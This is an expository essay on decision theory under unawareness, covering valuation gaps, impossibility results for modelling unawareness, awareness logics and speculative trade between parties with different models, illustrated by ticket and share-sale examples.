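# How More Aware Parties Exploit Expected-Utility Maximisers Who Do Not Know What Their Models Leave Out

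## What it means to leave possibilities out of a decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Its standard answer is expected utility theory, which ranks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing well given what one wants. An agent that follows the theory lists the states the world might be in and gives each a probability. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. It then works out a weighted sum for every action open to it:

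EU(action) = P(state 1) × utility in state 1 + P(state 2) × utility in state 2 + …

with one term for each state on the list, and takes the action with the highest total. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, put the rule in words: under uncertainty, prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. If utility is simply money, an agent values a gamble at its average payoff, and that assumption keeps the arithmetic below short.

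An expected-utility sum covers only the states the agent has listed. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists and economists, and later philosophers, have studied agents whose lists are too short. Such an agent can calculate correctly and still end up worse off than it expected, and someone with a longer list can foresee this and profit from it. Working out who profits, how, and what might stop them draws on game theory and the economics of contracts as well as decision theory.

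### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, extends a distinction made by the economist Frank Knight to separate unawareness from the more familiar cases of risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision-maker conceives of every relevant contingency and can assign each a probability, as with a fair die. Under ambiguity, she conceives of every contingency but has difficulty assigning probabilities. For example, she knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not in what proportion. The literature on ambiguity goes back to Ellsberg in 1961, as Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin note in *Ambiguity and awareness*. Under unawareness, she has not thought of some of the contingencies at all. Schipper describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

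*Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, defines an agent as aware of a possibility if and only if she could factor it into the decision at hand there and then, without gathering evidence or reflecting further. This differs from everyday usage, in which "aware" often means "know". Someone who lies awake wondering whether a lawsuit is coming does not know whether it is, but she is fully aware of the possibility. A buyer who would have thought of the lawsuit after an hour's reflection, but who signs before the hour is up, is unaware of it when she signs. An agent can therefore be unaware of a possibility without being especially dull.

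Leaving a possibility out is also different from giving it a probability of zero, although neither adds anything to the expected-utility sum. If somebody mentions the lawsuit, an agent that had never conceived of it may change its mind about the purchase, while an agent that had considered and dismissed it learns nothing new. A seller therefore has a reason to keep quiet around the unaware agent that he lacks with the agent that dismissed the lawsuit.

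### The full model and the restricted model

Measuring how much an agent loses by omitting a possibility requires two descriptions of the same decision. The full model contains every relevant possibility, as an outside observer would describe it. The restricted model is the part the agent has in mind. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, give an exact procedure for deriving the restricted model from the full one.

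Grant and Quiggin start from a game drawn as a tree, in which the players and chance (treated as a further player, "Nature") move in turn. A history is a sequence of moves, and a terminal history is a complete path from the start of the game to a payoff. To build the restricted game, they keep the terminal histories that the agent considers and delete the others, together with any partial history that led only to deleted ones. The remaining paths keep their payoffs and their order of moves, and any remaining moves that a player could not tell apart before are still indistinguishable. Only the chance probabilities have to change, because they no longer add up to one after a deletion. They divide each remaining probability by the sum of the remaining ones. If Nature had three moves with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the third is deleted, the other two become 0.5 each, which keeps their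 ratio the same.

A player may consider more possibilities late in a game than early on, so Grant and Quiggin add a perception mapping, a function that assigns to each history the set of terminal histories that the player moving there considers. The mapping must meet three conditions: a player's awareness is the same at any two points she cannot tell apart, she never forgets a terminal history she has considered, and she always regards at least one history as possible.

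The mapping also determines what players think about each other. A player can attribute to another only histories that she considers herself, so she believes the other considers only the histories that appear in both their models. A buyer who has never thought of the lawsuit assumes that the seller is not thinking of it either.

To the agent, a restricted game looks like an ordinary game, complete and consistent. A proposition can be true in every history the agent considers but false in the history actually under way. Grant and Quiggin say that the agent believes such a proposition, and they reserve "knowledge" for what the information available in the full game supports. The agent cannot discover the difference by reasoning alone, though showing this requires a proof.

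What an agent does with a restricted model depends on whether she allows for its being incomplete. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, call a decision-maker naive if she maximises expected payoff in the game she perceives and ignores the possibility that her model leaves something out. Each of her plans has a value in the perceived game and a value in the full game, and she can calculate only the first. An outside observer can calculate the second, as can she later, when she has learned more. A sophisticated agent makes some allowance for what she has not thought of. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, call such a person "consciously unaware" and hold that she may be justified in departing from expected utility theory.

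The more aware party is someone whose model contains at least one relevant possibility that another participant's model omits. This party need not have the full model or be cleverer in general. Because the label is relative, it can apply to both sides of a trade, as in Schipper's example of a share sale, where the owner and the buyer have each thought of something that the other has not.

### The valuation gap

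Suppose that the full model contains an event E which the agent's model leaves out, and that the agent is otherwise faultless: its payoffs are right and so are the relative probabilities of everything it does consider. Write V(E) for the option's expected payoff if E happens and V(not-E) for its expected payoff if E does not. The value in the full model is

full value = P(E) × V(E) + (1 − P(E)) × V(not-E).

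Deleting E and rescaling leaves the agent with the probabilities that would be correct if E were impossible, so its own figure is simply

naive value = V(not-E).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the valuation gap:

gap = P(E) × (naive value − V(E)).

A ticket pays its holder 100 in state A and nothing in state B. In state C, which the buyer has never conceived of, the holder must pay out 100.

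| State | Payoff to the holder | Probability in the full model | Probability in the buyer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | −100 | 0.2 | absent |
| Expected value | | 20 | 50 |

The buyer values the ticket at 50, but in the full model it is worth 40 + 0 − 20 = 20. The formula gives the difference directly: 0.2 × (50 − (−100)) = 30. The buyer accepts any price below 50, so a seller who holds such a ticket and knows of C gains from selling it at any price between 20 and 50. If she pays 45, she believes she is 5 ahead, but in the full model she loses 25 on average and the seller gains 25.

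The gap can also be negative. If the ticket paid its holder 200 in C instead of costing 100, its full value would be 80 and the gap −30. A naive owner would sell it for anything over 50, and a buyer who knew of C would profit. Omissions can therefore harm sellers as well as buyers, and the omitted possibility can be a favourable one.

Studying A and B more carefully does not narrow the gap. The buyer already has their relative odds exactly right, and as long as C does not occur, the results she sees will tend to support her estimate, since A and B occur equally often.

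The formula assumes that rescaling gives the true probabilities conditional on not-E. This holds when Nature moves only once, at the start, as in Grant and Quiggin's single-player version. Their general recipe rescales at each chance move separately, and with several such moves the results can differ from the true conditional probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between left and right, and a second fair coin is tossed only after left. If "left, then tails" is deleted, the first coin still gives each side probability 1/2, so "left, then heads" now has probability 1/2. Its true probability, given that "left, then tails" does not happen, is 1/3. In such cases the gap is still the naive value minus the full value, but it has to be calculated from the tree instead of the formula.

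A gap is a mistake about what an option is worth, and it does not always lower the decision-maker's return. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defines the value of awareness as the improvement in expected return when a decision-maker takes every state into account in choosing. In his two-state case, the states are equally likely and the decision-maker has thought of only one of them. For example, a farmer who has never conceived of a dry year might put everything into a crop that yields 2 if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry. He expects 2, but the true average is 1, so the gap is 1. The gap is the same whatever else he could have planted, but his loss depends on those alternatives. If he can only shift output one for one between wet years and dry, every efficient plan averages 1 and full awareness would not have helped him. If he could have had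 close to 2 in both kinds of year, overlooking dry years has reduced his average yield by close to 1.

Much of this analysis depends on treating unawareness as deletion, meaning that the agent's model omits some states entirely. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proposed in 2006 that an unaware agent instead has a coarser model, which lumps together states that differ in some respect it has not conceived of. In Quiggin's analysis, if such an agent assumes that every unconsidered contingency keeps its default value (no lawsuit, say), the results are the same as under deletion. If it considers only plans whose payoff is the same across the states it lumps together, then in his symmetric two-state case it still picks the best plan, so the value of awareness is zero. Grant and Quiggin prefer deletion for games with several moves, partly because it is hard to assign a payoff to two merged histories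 that originally had different payoffs. Deletion also suits cases like the ticket, where the buyer acts as if the bad state did not exist.

### Honest error and manipulation

An agent can lose by leaving a possibility out of its model even when no other party exploits the omission. In Grant and Quiggin's single-player example, a decision-maker must approve or reject a project. Her model includes a low-damage hazard but not a high-damage one, and the benefit exceeds the expected damage, so she approves. Once the high-damage hazard is included, the expected damage from going ahead without a study exceeds the benefit, so she should have rejected the project. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis 2015) also studies a single agent, which has correct probabilities for the events it is aware of and understands its actions and payoffs. The agent can still process information so wrongly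 that receiving more of it leaves the agent worse off.

Two people can also trade when neither has thought of C. If such a seller lets the ticket go for 45 because he needs the cash, the buyer still overpays by 25 in the full model and the seller still gains 25, just as in the exploitative sale. Manipulation requires that the other party know the agent's model lacks C and choose its offer or its silence accordingly. A seller who knows of C but assumes the buyer does too is not manipulating her, even if his price falls between 20 and 50.

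This is a difference in money as well as motive once there is more than one ticket. If half the tickets cost their holder 100 in C and the other half pay 200, the first sort is worth 20 and the second 80, but a naive buyer values both at 50. When a seller who knows no more than she does offers her tickets at random for 45, she gains an average of 5 per ticket. A seller who knows of C keeps the good tickets and offers her only the bad ones at the same price, so she loses an average of 25 per ticket. Her model and her arithmetic are the same in both cases. Her errors may offset one another over many decisions when they arise by chance, but not when someone else picks which decisions she faces.

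A seller can gain as much by staying silent as by choosing his offer well. If he mentions C, the buyer adds it to her model, and if she gives it the right probability, she will pay no more than 20. Selling at 45 without mentioning C therefore earns him 25 more, even if everything he tells her about A and B is accurate.

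## Why a naive agent cannot suspect what it is missing

The buyer who values the ticket at 50 when it is worth 20 cannot find a mistake by checking her work. If she is naive, she also cannot suspect that anything is missing. Both claims require a formal account of knowledge, and the one economists ordinarily use does not allow for possibilities that a person has never considered.

### Knowledge in a standard state space

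The ordinary account of knowledge starts from a set S of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An event E is a set of states, and its negation ¬E is the rest of S. For example, the event "there is a lawsuit" is the set of all states with a lawsuit. At each state the agent regards certain states as possible, and she knows E if E holds in all of them. K(E) is the set of states at which she knows E. Since K(E) is also an event, she can know or fail to know it. For example, K¬K(E) is the set of states at which she knows that she does not know E.

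In the most common version of the standard state-space model, an agent who does not know something always knows that she does not know it. This property, called negative introspection, is too strong for an unaware agent. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will rule out the driveway he wants. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know.

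An obvious repair is to drop negative introspection and keep the rest. Dekel and his co-authors test this on a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at a canine one. On a silent night Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson infers nothing and still regards all three cases as possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems to be unaware of that possibility. But if we define unawareness as this lack of knowledge repeated at every level, the model implies that Watson is aware that he is unaware of the human intruder. He might reasonably know that he is missing something, but he cannot know that it is this particular event.

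### The impossibility proof

Dekel and colleagues therefore leave unawareness undefined and ask what conditions it should meet. They write U(E) for the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E. Here ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the empty set.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | K(S) = S | She always knows what is true in every state. |
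| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | If she is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. |
| KU-introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | She never knows that she is unaware of E. |
| AU-reflection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it. |

Necessitation covers trivial truths such as "either there is a lawsuit or there is not". Plausibility applies only to things the agent has not foreseen. Dekel and his co-authors describe a doctor fifty years earlier who did not foresee AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

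Each condition looks mild, but together they imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything. Schipper fits the proof on one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

Suppose the agent is unaware of E at some state. By AU-reflection, she is also unaware of U(E), the event that she is unaware of E. Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by KU-introspection, she does not know U(E) in any state, so the event "she does not know U(E)" is the whole set S. She therefore does not know S, which contradicts necessitation. Hence there is no state at which she is unaware of E.

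Giving up necessitation alone does not solve the problem. The argument has already shown, without using necessitation, that an agent who is unaware of something fails to know S. Most models also assume monotonicity, which says that if E implies F, an agent who knows E also knows F. Every event implies S, so an agent who fails to know S knows nothing. Dekel and his co-authors construct a three-state example that violates both assumptions, in which the agent is unaware of some events but not others. However, she is aware of some events without knowing even trivial truths about them, such as that each event implies itself. Once they require her to know these truths, if she is unaware of one thing, she is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

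They trace the problem to the standard model's use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. The analyst's descriptions must specify whether the regulations allow the driveway, but the owner's should not mention the regulations.

Some later papers dispute that the theorem rules out standard state-space models of unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces can represent at least two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with genuine unawareness violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot serve as a premise against the standard model. The disagreement is about which models can represent unawareness, not about whether people such as the driveway owner exist.

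### A separate space for each vocabulary

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) gives the analyst and the agent different states. Its model is a lattice, a collection of state spaces ordered so that higher spaces describe the world in a richer vocabulary. Each state in a higher space has a projection in every space below it, which is the same description with some facts erased.

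We can model a buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit with only two state spaces. The upper space has two states, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit". The lower space has a single state whose description does not mention lawsuits, and both upper states project onto it. Whichever upper state is true, the buyer regards only the lower state as possible.

The negation of "lawsuit" is the upper state "no lawsuit". The lower state belongs to neither, so an event and its negation no longer cover every state. The buyer does not know that there is a lawsuit, and she does not know that she does not know, because the sentence "she does not know that there is a lawsuit" cannot be stated in the lower space. In this model, lacking both kinds of knowledge makes her unaware of the lawsuit.

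Plausibility, KU-introspection and AU-reflection all hold here, and most of the proof still works. It shows that the buyer does not know the trivial truth "either there is a lawsuit or there is not". This is no longer a contradiction, because stating that truth requires a word she lacks. In the lattice, an agent is aware of an event exactly when she knows the trivial truths expressible in its vocabulary, so the proof's conclusion only restates that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. Necessitation still holds for the union of all the spaces.

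Knowledge in the lattice otherwise has its usual properties. Whatever the buyer knows is true, and if she knows something, she knows that she knows it. Heifetz and colleagues stress that she only perceives fewer facts than there are and is not deluded. She can still misprice the firm by valuing it as if no lawsuit could occur. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) also uses incomplete states, but puts them in a single space and defines what an agent is aware of by a correspondence on that space.

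### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Computer scientists had already proposed another solution. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) introduced a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. The awareness structures that grew out of this work keep the complete states and attach to each a list of the sentences the agent is aware of in that state. She knows a sentence implicitly if it is true in every state she regards as possible, and explicitly if it is also on her list.

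The impossibility proof assumes that if two sentences are true in exactly the same states, an agent who knows one also knows the other. Explicit knowledge does not satisfy this assumption. For example, "it will rain or it will not" and "there is a lawsuit or there is not" are both true in every state, but a buyer whose list contains no sentences about lawsuits explicitly knows only the first.

Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret when it is not also explicit, and compares it to Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. He also points out that awareness structures suit an outside observer better than the agent, since showing the structure to the buyer would make her aware of the lawsuit. He concedes that part of this criticism is unfair, because Fagin and Halpern were addressing the wider problem of agents who do not see all the logical consequences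 of what they know. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, thinks implicit belief can usefully represent the information that agents could in principle reach from their explicit beliefs.

### Believing that nothing is missing

The discussion so far concerns what an agent can know about a particular omitted event. Grant and Quiggin prove that in their games, where unawareness means the deletion of histories, she cannot hold even the vaguer belief that her model omits something.

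As before, a player believes a proposition if it is true in every history she regards as possible, and she is aware of it if she believes it or believes that she does not know it. Grant and Quiggin add phrases of the form "there is a proposition q such that…" to the language, so that "there is a proposition of which I am unaware" becomes a sentence that can be true or false. Their Proposition 3 states that, at every point in the game, the player whose turn it is believes this sentence to be false.

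The proof relies on the game being finite. Each proposition amounts to a list of the histories in which it is true, and there are finitely many such lists, so we can check a claim about all propositions one proposition at a time. The ticket buyer considers two states, A and B, which give her four propositions: "A", "B", "A or B", and a contradiction that holds in neither. She believes "A or B", and she believes that she does not know the other three, so she is aware of all four. "I am aware of every proposition" is therefore true throughout her restricted model, and by definition she believes it. The full model has eight propositions, and she has not checked the four that hold in state C.

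So the naive buyer has a definite but false belief that her model is complete. Experience within the game does not remove this belief, because Proposition 3 still applies to a player who remembers overlooking something at earlier moves and sees that other players are overlooking things now. She also cannot foresee her own discoveries, because the only histories she can attribute to her later self, or to other players, are those she considers now.

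Proposition 3 follows from how the model defines belief. It is not evidence about people, many of whom do suspect that they have missed something. Grant and Quiggin conclude that any grounds for this suspicion must come from outside the model, and they look for those grounds in induction from past surprises.

### Models in which an agent can doubt

Proposition 3 fails in Fagin and Halpern's setting because the states there are complete even when the agent's list is short. "Lawsuit" is missing from the buyer's list at every state she considers possible, so "There is a sentence of which I am unaware" is true at all of them, and she knows it implicitly. This sentence does not mention lawsuits, so it can be on her list even though "lawsuit" is not. If it is, she knows it explicitly.

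The early logics of awareness could not express the sentence "there is something I am unaware of". An agent in them could know that she was unaware of something only by knowing that she was unaware of a specific fact, which KU-introspection forbids. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, which first appeared in 2006, Halpern and Rêgo (2018) add variables that stand for arbitrary sentences, together with "there exists" and "for all". An agent in their logic can explicitly know that she is unaware of some fact without being able to name one.

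People are more often unsure whether they have missed anything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) models this by letting the language differ between worlds. An agent can consider possible one world where her list contains every sentence and another where it leaves some out, so she does not know whether she is aware of everything.

Walker (2014), in *Unawareness with “possible” possible worlds*, allows an agent to be wrong in either direction about whether she is fully aware. He evaluates sentences in two stages, which Grant and Quiggin describe as subjective and objective. The agent's conjecture about whether she is fully aware enters at the subjective stage and determines what she believes. At the objective stage, an outside observer assesses whether she is fully aware. A buyer can therefore worry when she has overlooked nothing, or be confident when she has overlooked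 the lawsuit. Both his work and that of Halpern and Rêgo let an agent express doubt about her model, but leave open when she ought to doubt it.

### Unawareness and probability zero

Schipper (2010), in *Revealed Unawareness*, uses a test based on choices to answer the objection that this apparatus is unnecessary because an agent who ignores the lawsuit behaves just like one who gives it probability zero. He quotes a referee who called this equivalence folk wisdom among readers of the literature.

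The test relies on null events. An event is null for an agent if changing what her options yield in that event never affects how she ranks them. If she gives an event probability zero, the event is null, but its negation has probability one and so cannot be null. If she is unaware of an event, both the event and its negation are null, because she does not distinguish between them.

Schipper illustrates this with a buyer choosing between three contracts for a firm. Contract 1 makes her responsible for a possible lawsuit. Contract 2 makes the seller responsible. Contract 3 also makes the seller responsible, but she pays him extra if no lawsuit occurs. Suppose that the lawsuit would cost 100 and the extra payment is 10. The expected cost of these terms to her is then:

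| Buyer's attitude to the lawsuit | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Probability 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Probability 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Unaware | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but rejects contract 3, which charges her 10 for nothing. Only the unaware buyer is indifferent among all three, so she would agree to pay the 10 as readily as she would take on the lawsuit.

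The test assumes that reading contract 3 does not make her think of the lawsuit, although the contract has a clause about it. Schipper accepts that this may be unrealistic. If the fine print can alert her, running the test may remove the unawareness the observer is trying to measure. The observer may still detect it afterwards. If she prefers one option to another, considers a third, and then reverses her preference between the first two, something about the third option has made her aware of a new event. Her choices do not reveal which event, and some cases of unawareness produce no such reversal.

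An analyst can represent the unaware buyer with zeros by pooling the states from all the spaces and giving probability zero to every state outside the buyer's own space. "Lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" then both get zero, which is possible because all the probability lies on states that don't specify whether there is a lawsuit. Schipper shows that this reproduces her choices exactly, but he denies that the zeros are her beliefs. A person cannot sincerely claim that she gives an event probability zero because she is unaware of it, since making the claim involves thinking about the event.

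### Why coherence gives no warning

The axioms of expected utility theory are conditions on an agent's preferences. Schipper works out what they imply for an agent whose awareness may vary. He gives her a separate preference ordering for each space in the lattice and imposes the usual conditions on each. For instance, she can rank any two options, her rankings are transitive, and mixing two options with a third in equal proportion does not reverse their order. He also links preferences to awareness by requiring that she be indifferent between options that agree in every state of her own space, even if they differ elsewhere.

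Schipper proves that an agent meets these conditions if and only if, at each level of awareness, some utility function and some set of probabilities represent her as maximising expected utility over the states at that level. He calls this awareness-dependent expected utility. Her rankings at one level need not resemble those at another, and even her tastes may change between levels. A person might prefer onions to any other food until he hears that a scientist suspects them of causing a fatal disease. Schipper needs a further axiom to keep the utilities the same across levels, and he doubts that it holds except in special cases.

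The ticket buyer is therefore coherent when she values the ticket at 50, and she would be just as coherent valuing it at 20 if she knew of C. Checking her choices for intransitivity or any other violation of the axioms would find nothing in either case, because the axioms only constrain how her choices relate to one another. To detect the gap between the two valuations, she would have to compare her choices with a model that includes C, which she does not have.

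### Missing a particular event and doubting the whole model

A buyer cannot know that she is unaware of the lawsuit, because knowing it would put the lawsuit into her model. She can still believe that her model probably leaves something out, as long as she does not judge beliefs only by whether they are true within that model. She can therefore reflect on how often she has been surprised before, correct her confidence that the model is complete, and stop treating 50 as an average over everything that might happen.

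She cannot choose to reflect on the lawsuit in the same way. It might occur to her during an hour's thought, but she cannot decide to spend the hour thinking about it. If she is naive, she also sees no reason to spend an hour searching for further possibilities, because she believes there are none.

Doubting her model does not help the buyer find a better price either. The valuation gap can be positive or negative, so even if she is convinced that she has overlooked something, she cannot tell whether 50 is too much or too little.

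## Trade and bets against a more aware party

If the owner of a share is ready to sell it for 100, he may know a reason why it is worth less, so a careful buyer asks herself why he is selling before she pays. Checking her own model does not protect a buyer who has overlooked something, and asking this question may not protect her either. In an example from *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2003), the question does not help the buyer because her model includes an innocent reason for the sale.

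### A share that both sides want to trade

In Schipper's version of the example, a share in a firm is worth 100 as things stand. A possible lawsuit would lower its value by 20, and a possible innovation would raise it by 20. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and the buyer only of the innovation. Neither knows whether their event will happen, but each knows that the other has not thought of it. The buyer offers 100.

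The 2003 version uses steps of 10 instead of 20 and leaves out probabilities, because the argument for trade does not need them. Heifetz and colleagues assume only that a person strictly prefers to sell at a given price if the share is worth no more than that price in every state he considers possible, and less in at least one. He strictly prefers to buy if it is worth at least that price in every such state, and more in at least one. If it is worth exactly that price in every such state, he is indifferent but still willing to trade.

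The owner thinks the share could be worth 80 or 100, so he strictly prefers to sell at 100. The buyer thinks it could be worth 100 or 120, so she strictly prefers to buy at that price. She knows that he has not thought of the innovation, and she can attribute to him only possibilities that are in her own model. She therefore believes that he values the share at exactly 100 whatever happens and has no reason to refuse her offer. He explains her willingness to buy in the same way. Each is mistaken about why the other is trading, but neither sees anything left to explain.

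Grant and Quiggin obtain the same result when they model the example as a game. Nature determines whether the innovation and the lawsuit occur, the buyer decides whether to make an offer, and the owner then decides whether to accept it. Neither player sees Nature's moves. In the buyer's restricted game, making no offer yields zero for certain, while an offer yields a gain if the owner accepts and the innovation occurs, and zero otherwise. In the owner's restricted game, accepting yields zero for certain, while refusing yields a loss if the lawsuit occurs. The buyer therefore offers and the owner accepts, each playing a best response in the game as they perceive it.

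This result depends on the price. At exactly 100, neither side finds the other's behaviour puzzling. If the buyer offered 101, the owner would have to wonder why, because he thinks the buyer values the share at 100.

### Who loses, and by how much

We need probabilities to find out who loses from the sale. Suppose the innovation has probability 0.1, the lawsuit has probability 0.5, and the two are independent.

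| What happens | Value of the share | Probability in the full model | In the buyer's model | In the owner's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 100 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Innovation only | 120 | 0.05 | 0.1 | absent |
| Lawsuit only | 80 | 0.45 | absent | 0.5 |
| Both events | 100 | 0.05 | absent | absent |
| Expected value | | 92 | 102 | 90 |

The buyer pays 100 for a share worth 92, so she loses 8 on average and the owner gains 8. Before the sale, she expected to gain 2 and he expected to gain 10. Their expected gains add up to 12, although anything one side gains comes from the other.

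The buyer loses here only because the lawsuit is more likely than the innovation. If we swap the two probabilities, the share is worth 108 and the owner loses 8 by selling it. In general, if an innovation worth G has probability p and a lawsuit costing L has probability q, a buyer who pays the status quo price gains pG − qL on average. The buyer knows only the first term and the owner only the second, so neither can tell who gains from the trade.

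### An owner who knows of both events

Now suppose the owner has thought of the innovation as well as the lawsuit, while the buyer's model stays the same. He knows the share is worth 92, and he can sell it to her at any price below 102. At 101 he gains 9 on average, while she believes she has gained 1. The most he can extract is just under 10, which is her valuation gap. Knowing of the innovation also protects him from selling for less than the share is worth, since he would previously have accepted 91.

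The higher price need not make her suspicious. If she still believes that he has never thought of the innovation, she thinks he values the share at 100 and is pleased with a profit of 1. If she believes that he has thought of it, he seems to be selling a share he values at 102 for 101, which an ordinary reason such as a need for cash would explain.

Only this second sale is manipulation, because the owner sets his price according to what the buyer's model omits and does not tell her about the lawsuit. In the first sale, each side knows what the other has overlooked, but neither uses that knowledge. The buyer offers the status quo price, and the owner would accept 100 from anyone, regardless of what that person was aware of. If he hid the lawsuit to keep her offer at 100, he would be manipulating her in that sale too.

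Manipulation raises the buyer's average loss on a single share from 8 to at most 10. The increase is much larger when the more aware party can also choose which trades to make.

### Selection

The ticket seller who knew of state C profited by keeping the good tickets and offering the naive buyer only the bad ones. If a more aware party can buy as well as sell, it can profit from both kinds of error.

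Suppose a naive trader values shares in each of many firms at 100 and will buy or sell them at that price. Because of costs and benefits she has not thought of, half the shares are worth 90 in the full model and half are worth 110. A partner who can tell them apart sells her only shares worth 90 and buys from her only shares worth 110. She loses an average of 10 per trade, even though her valuations are correct on average.

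Let e be her error on a share, meaning her valuation minus the full value, and let d be +1 when she buys and −1 when she sells. If she trades at her own valuation, her expected loss on a trade is d × e, and over many trades

average loss = (average of d) × (average of e) + covariance of d and e.

The covariance measures how much the direction of her trades varies with her errors. When chance decides the direction, the covariance is zero, and if her errors also average zero, she loses nothing on average. When a fully informed partner chooses the direction, she buys whenever e is positive and sells whenever it is negative. Her average loss is then the average size of her errors, ignoring their sign. Her valuations would protect her against such a partner only if they were right for every share.

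Her partner can profit without the full model. If he picks the right side of the trade 60 per cent of the time, she loses 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 per trade on average. She could leave a margin, for example by buying only at 95 and selling only at 105, which would halve her loss against the fully informed partner. But if her errors vary in size, he can trade only when the error is larger than the margin. Discovering one omission also does little to help her if her model leaves out something different for each firm. Learning about a lawsuit at one firm does not correct her price for the next, where the problem may be a patent.

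An agent who habitually overlooks costs and buys more often than she sells loses on average even when her trades arise by chance. Selection by a more aware party matters most when an agent's mistakes have no general direction, because she would otherwise break even on average.

### Why fully aware agents refuse to speculate

An agent who is aware of every relevant possibility can defend herself against selection by drawing conclusions from her partner's choices. Suppose a share is worth either 80 or 120, with equal probability, and the buyer knows the owner has found out which. If she offers the average value of 100, he accepts only when the share is worth 80, so she loses 20 whenever the sale goes through. The same reasoning applies to every offer between 80 and 120. She therefore offers no more than 80, and the owner has nothing to gain by selling to her.

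Economists have generalised this reasoning in a family of no-trade theorems. Galanis (2018) reviews them in *Speculation Under Unawareness*, then examines which still hold under unawareness. The theorems use the concepts of a common prior and common knowledge. People have a common prior if their beliefs derive from the same initial probabilities and differ only because they have received different information. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

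Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to the same event. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey considered people who have already shared out goods and risks so that no exchange could make one of them better off without making another worse off. They showed that when these people later receive private information, it cannot become common knowledge that some new trade would benefit at least one of them and harm none. So private information alone gives them no reason to trade if their willingness to trade would be common knowledge.

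Two people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet, in which one side wins whatever the other loses. Suppose they did. There would then be a set of states, containing the true one, in each of which both people expect to gain and know that the state is in the set. Each person's information divides this set into groups of states that the person cannot tell apart. The first person expects to gain in each of her groups, so she also expects to gain on average over the whole set, and the same is true of the second person. But they are averaging over the same states with the same prior, and their winnings add up to zero in every state, so they cannot both gain on average.

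In the share sale, the buyer averages over states without a lawsuit and the owner over states without an innovation. They have no common list of states over which to add their expectations, so the contradiction does not arise. Her knowledge otherwise has its usual properties, which in a standard model would rule out speculation between rational people.

### What common knowledge excludes

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, add probabilities to the model and show that a common prior is no longer enough to rule out speculative trade in every state, as it is when everyone is fully aware. It still rules out common certainty that both sides strictly prefer to trade. Common certainty is defined like common knowledge, but with "assigns probability one to" in place of "knows". The 2013 paper proves this second result for finitely many states, and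 Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, extend it to infinitely many.

In the share sale at 100, it is common knowledge that both sides are willing to trade. Both also strictly prefer to trade, but neither knows this about the other. The owner thinks the buyer is indifferent, because the innovation that makes her keen to buy is not in his model, and she makes the same mistake about him. The theorem therefore does not rule out the sale.

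It does not prevent the fully aware owner from selling at 101 either. Suppose the buyer believes that he has never thought of the innovation. She expects to gain 1 and believes that he does too, so in her view both sides strictly prefer to trade. She must also believe that her offer of 101 puzzles him, because as far as he can see she values the share at 100. In her view, then, their strict preferences are not common knowledge. But thinking that he is puzzled gives her no reason to refuse a bargain.

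Galanis (2008) describes the general pattern using the "common state space", the richest set of descriptions that everyone is commonly known to be aware of. Results from the standard model hold for this space but can fail outside it. In the share sale, the common space contains only one description, in which the share is worth 100 and neither event exists. The two sides cannot disagree within that space, and their reasons for trading both lie outside it.

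The theorems also concern only speculative trade, which Schipper defines as trade due purely to differences in information or awareness. If the owner needs cash, or the buyer can put the firm to better use, both can strictly prefer to trade and this can be common knowledge, whether or not anyone has overlooked a lawsuit. Most purchases involve some such reason. The theorems therefore don't rule out a trade in which the seller knows of the lawsuit and profits because the buyer has valued the firm without considering it.

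### A bet that both sides always want

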